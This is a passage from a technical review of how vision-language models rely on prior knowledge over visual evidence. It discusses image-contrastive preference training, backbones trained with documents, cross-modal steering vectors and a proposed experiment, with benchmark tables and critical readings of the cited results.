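To make training examples, a VLM chose how to edit or replace an existing picture and wrote a question and answer about the result. The researchers then damaged the picture by blurring it, pixelating it or changing its content. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$, a good image $I_w$ and a damaged one $I_l$, the loss is

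$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,r(I_w)-r(I_l)\,]\big),\qquad r(I)=\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid Q,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid Q,I)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability from the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the original model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The loss falls when training raises the answer's probability given the good image relative to its probability given the damaged one. This method resembles visual contrastive decoding, except that training builds the comparison between the two images into the weights.

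In an invented example with $\alpha=1$, the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 with the clear image and 0.5 with the damaged one. If training changes these to 0.66 and 0.25, their ratios to the original probabilities are 1.1 and 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44. If training instead leaves the first probability at 0.6 and lowers the second to 0.2, the ratios are 1.0 and 0.4, and the loss again falls to 0.44. The model can therefore reduce this loss just by becoming less confident about damaged images, without getting better at reading clear ones.

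The examples also differ from the false passages of Li, Rawat and colleagues. If an edit turned a yellow banana blue, the training would make "yellow" less probable for the edited picture but would not teach the model to answer "blue".

#### Gains and losses

| Model | ViLP with hint | ViLP without hint | MM-Vet (general ability) | Captions naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.7 → 34.2% | 37.7 → 39.3% | 31.1 → 32.3 | 49.1 → 45.0% |
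| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 → 38.2% | 41.5 → 42.5% | 36.1 → 37.5 | 48.3 → 42.6% |
| Cambrian-8B | 8.7 → 20.8% | 32.5 → 39.3% | 51.4 → 51.7 | 14.5 → 11.4% |

Luo and colleagues found no loss on the general benchmarks, whereas remedies damaged some text models. But the gains on ViLP are modest. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 4.5 points, or 27 of the 600 questions with unusual answers. Ordinary preference training, which uses pairs of answers, reached 31.3%, and changing the image instead of the answer got 17 more questions right than that.

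The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA also improved on the pictures that fit the expected answer, from 71.3% to 75.0% with the hint. Just learning to rely less on expectations would not obviously help with these pictures, so part of the gain is probably a general improvement in answering questions about pictures.

Another reason Cambrian's large gain is hard to interpret is that much of it could come from shorter answers. ViLP requires single-word answers, and before the training Cambrian broke this rule in 62% of cases when the hint was present. It scored 8.7%, but would have scored 47.9% if its longer correct answers had counted.

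Fine-tuning on WhatIfVis, where the pictures actually contradicted memory, produced a much larger gain. The two tests use different models and scoring, so the size of the difference means little. Still, teaching a model the unusual answer is a more direct remedy than teaching it to distrust a blurred picture.

### A backbone trained with documents

If the two problems share a cause, a text model that has learned to use documents should be a better base for a VLM. Lee, Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing this.

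The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 29,000 instruction examples, with or without relevant documents. On questions whose documents contradicted common knowledge, training with documents raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points. When no document was available, models trained with documents did worse than those trained without them. The researchers then turned every model into a VLM using the same images and procedure, so that only the backbone's earlier training differed.

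The VLMs with document-trained backbones hallucinated less by most measures. The gain was under one point for each backbone on POPE's yes-or-no questions, and between 1.5 and 6.4 points on a similar part of another benchmark, AMBER. One AMBER measure, normally the share of captions containing a hallucination, got worse for two of the three backbones, rising from 39.8% to 47.2% for Llama 3.1, although the paper marks higher values as better.

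Scores on four general tests of vision and language also rose slightly, so the document-trained backbone may be a little better overall. A small overall improvement would not explain why the gap on LLaVA-Wild, a set of open questions about pictures, widened from 8.8 to 18.1 points when the grader had to penalise hallucinations heavily.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues conclude that the habit of using documents transfers to images. One of their own controls makes this less certain. They also trained Llama 3.1 to predict the text of the document as well as the response, which encourages it to memorise the document:

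| Training of the backbone | Text: documents that contradict memory | Images: AMBER questions (F1) | Images: LLaVA-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 60.7 | 66.5 | 55.7 |
| Documents, predicting document and response | 47.0 | 70.6 | 62.7 |
| Documents, predicting the response only | 72.3 | 71.7 | 74.2 |

The backbone in the middle row handled contradicting documents worst, yet it made a better VLM than the one trained without documents. If a preference for context over memory was what transferred, this backbone should have made the worst VLM. Training on longer inputs, or on detailed and factual responses, may have helped instead. The bottom row fits the idea of transfer better, since that backbone did best on both text and images.

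These benchmarks also contain few pictures that contradict common knowledge, and Lee, Yoon and colleagues didn't test their VLMs on counterfactual images.

### Steering a VLM with directions from text

Steering is a more precise test of transfer because it changes only one direction in the model's internal state. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took directions from text-only backbones and used them in the VLMs built on those backbones.

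They collected sentences containing words for a visual concept, such as numbers for counting. In the simplest of three methods, they averaged the backbone's internal states at those words and subtracted the average at the other words in the same sentences. They then added the resulting direction to the VLM's states at the image tokens, the text tokens or both. In a demonstration with a yellow-orange picture, adding a direction for "red" from the text model changed the VLM's answer to "orange" and, at greater strength, to "red".

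On ordinary pictures, the best setting raised accuracy on spatial relations by 7.3 points in both PaliGemma2-3B (76.0% to 83.3%) and Idefics3-8B (73.3% to 80.7%). The largest gain in counting was 3.3 points, from 59.3% to 62.7%. The paper's abstract attributes this gain to averaging, but its results table shows that it came from a sparse autoencoder and that averaging gained at most 2.7 points.

These percentages are all multiples of two thirds of a point, which suggests that each task had 150 test questions. If so, the best gains were 11 more correct answers on spatial relations and 5 more on counting, each the largest from nine combinations of method and tokens. The gain on spatial relations appears in all three VLMs and is fairly convincing, but the gain on counting could easily be chance.

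The VLMs therefore still use directions that their backbones learned from text, even for information that arrives as an image. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found the same in models that produce both text and pictures. In one of them, steering pictures with directions learned from text had on average 84% of the effect of steering them with directions learned from pictures. For steering text with directions learned from pictures, the corresponding figure was 74%. Directions for emotion transferred well, but those for left versus right mostly didn't.

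None of this tests whether a model prefers memory to evidence. A direction for counting separates number words from other words. Adding it to a question about the five-legged horse might make numbers more prominent, but this shouldn't favor "five" over "four", since both are numbers. The direction that Minder and colleagues found in Llama instead separates using the context from ignoring it, whatever the topic.

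### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trains or steers a model only on conflicts between documents and memory and then tests it on counterfactual images, or does the reverse. The steering experiment would be fairly easy to run with existing materials. An experimenter would learn a steering direction in a VLM from false sentences paired with instructions to use or ignore them, then apply it to counterfactual pictures without any instruction. The experiment would also need a direction learned from pictures in the same VLM, to show how much steering can achieve on these items.

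| Result of the direction from documents | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Switches answers about colour and about number | the same control acts on documents and pictures |
| Switches answers about colour only | the control is shared, but the number never reached a usable form |
| Fails on both, while the direction from pictures works | the controls differ, or act at different layers |
| Fails on both, as does the direction from pictures | nothing about sharing |

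To tell apart the two meanings in the third row, the experimenter would have to try the direction from documents at every layer.

The reverse test would take a steering direction found with pictures and apply it to documents. Its result would be easier to interpret because a document can state the answer outright, which rules out weak visual evidence as the reason for a failure.

Random directions alone would not be a sufficient control. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, gave VLMs a screenshot along with a sentence that named an outdated location for the target. They compared each model's internal states with those for an irrelevant sentence, found 16 directions that captured much of the difference, and removed a quarter of the difference along them. This corrected 60 of 66 errors. But when they shuffled which states they compared before finding the directions, the new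 ones still corrected 59. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the experimenter has found the only directions that matter. (The method is also a diagnostic and not a practical remedy, since each correction requires a second run with the irrelevant sentence.)

A training version would fine-tune a VLM only on documents that contradict what it remembers, then test it on pictures. A further weakness of this version is that the model might just learn to obey phrases such as "according to the context", which would help with any kind of input. Neutral questions would avoid this. Suppose a VLM trained only on false sentences about capitals began to answer "five" when shown a five-legged horse and asked how many legs "this animal" has, but still answered "four" for ordinary horses. Obedience to instructions could not explain that change.
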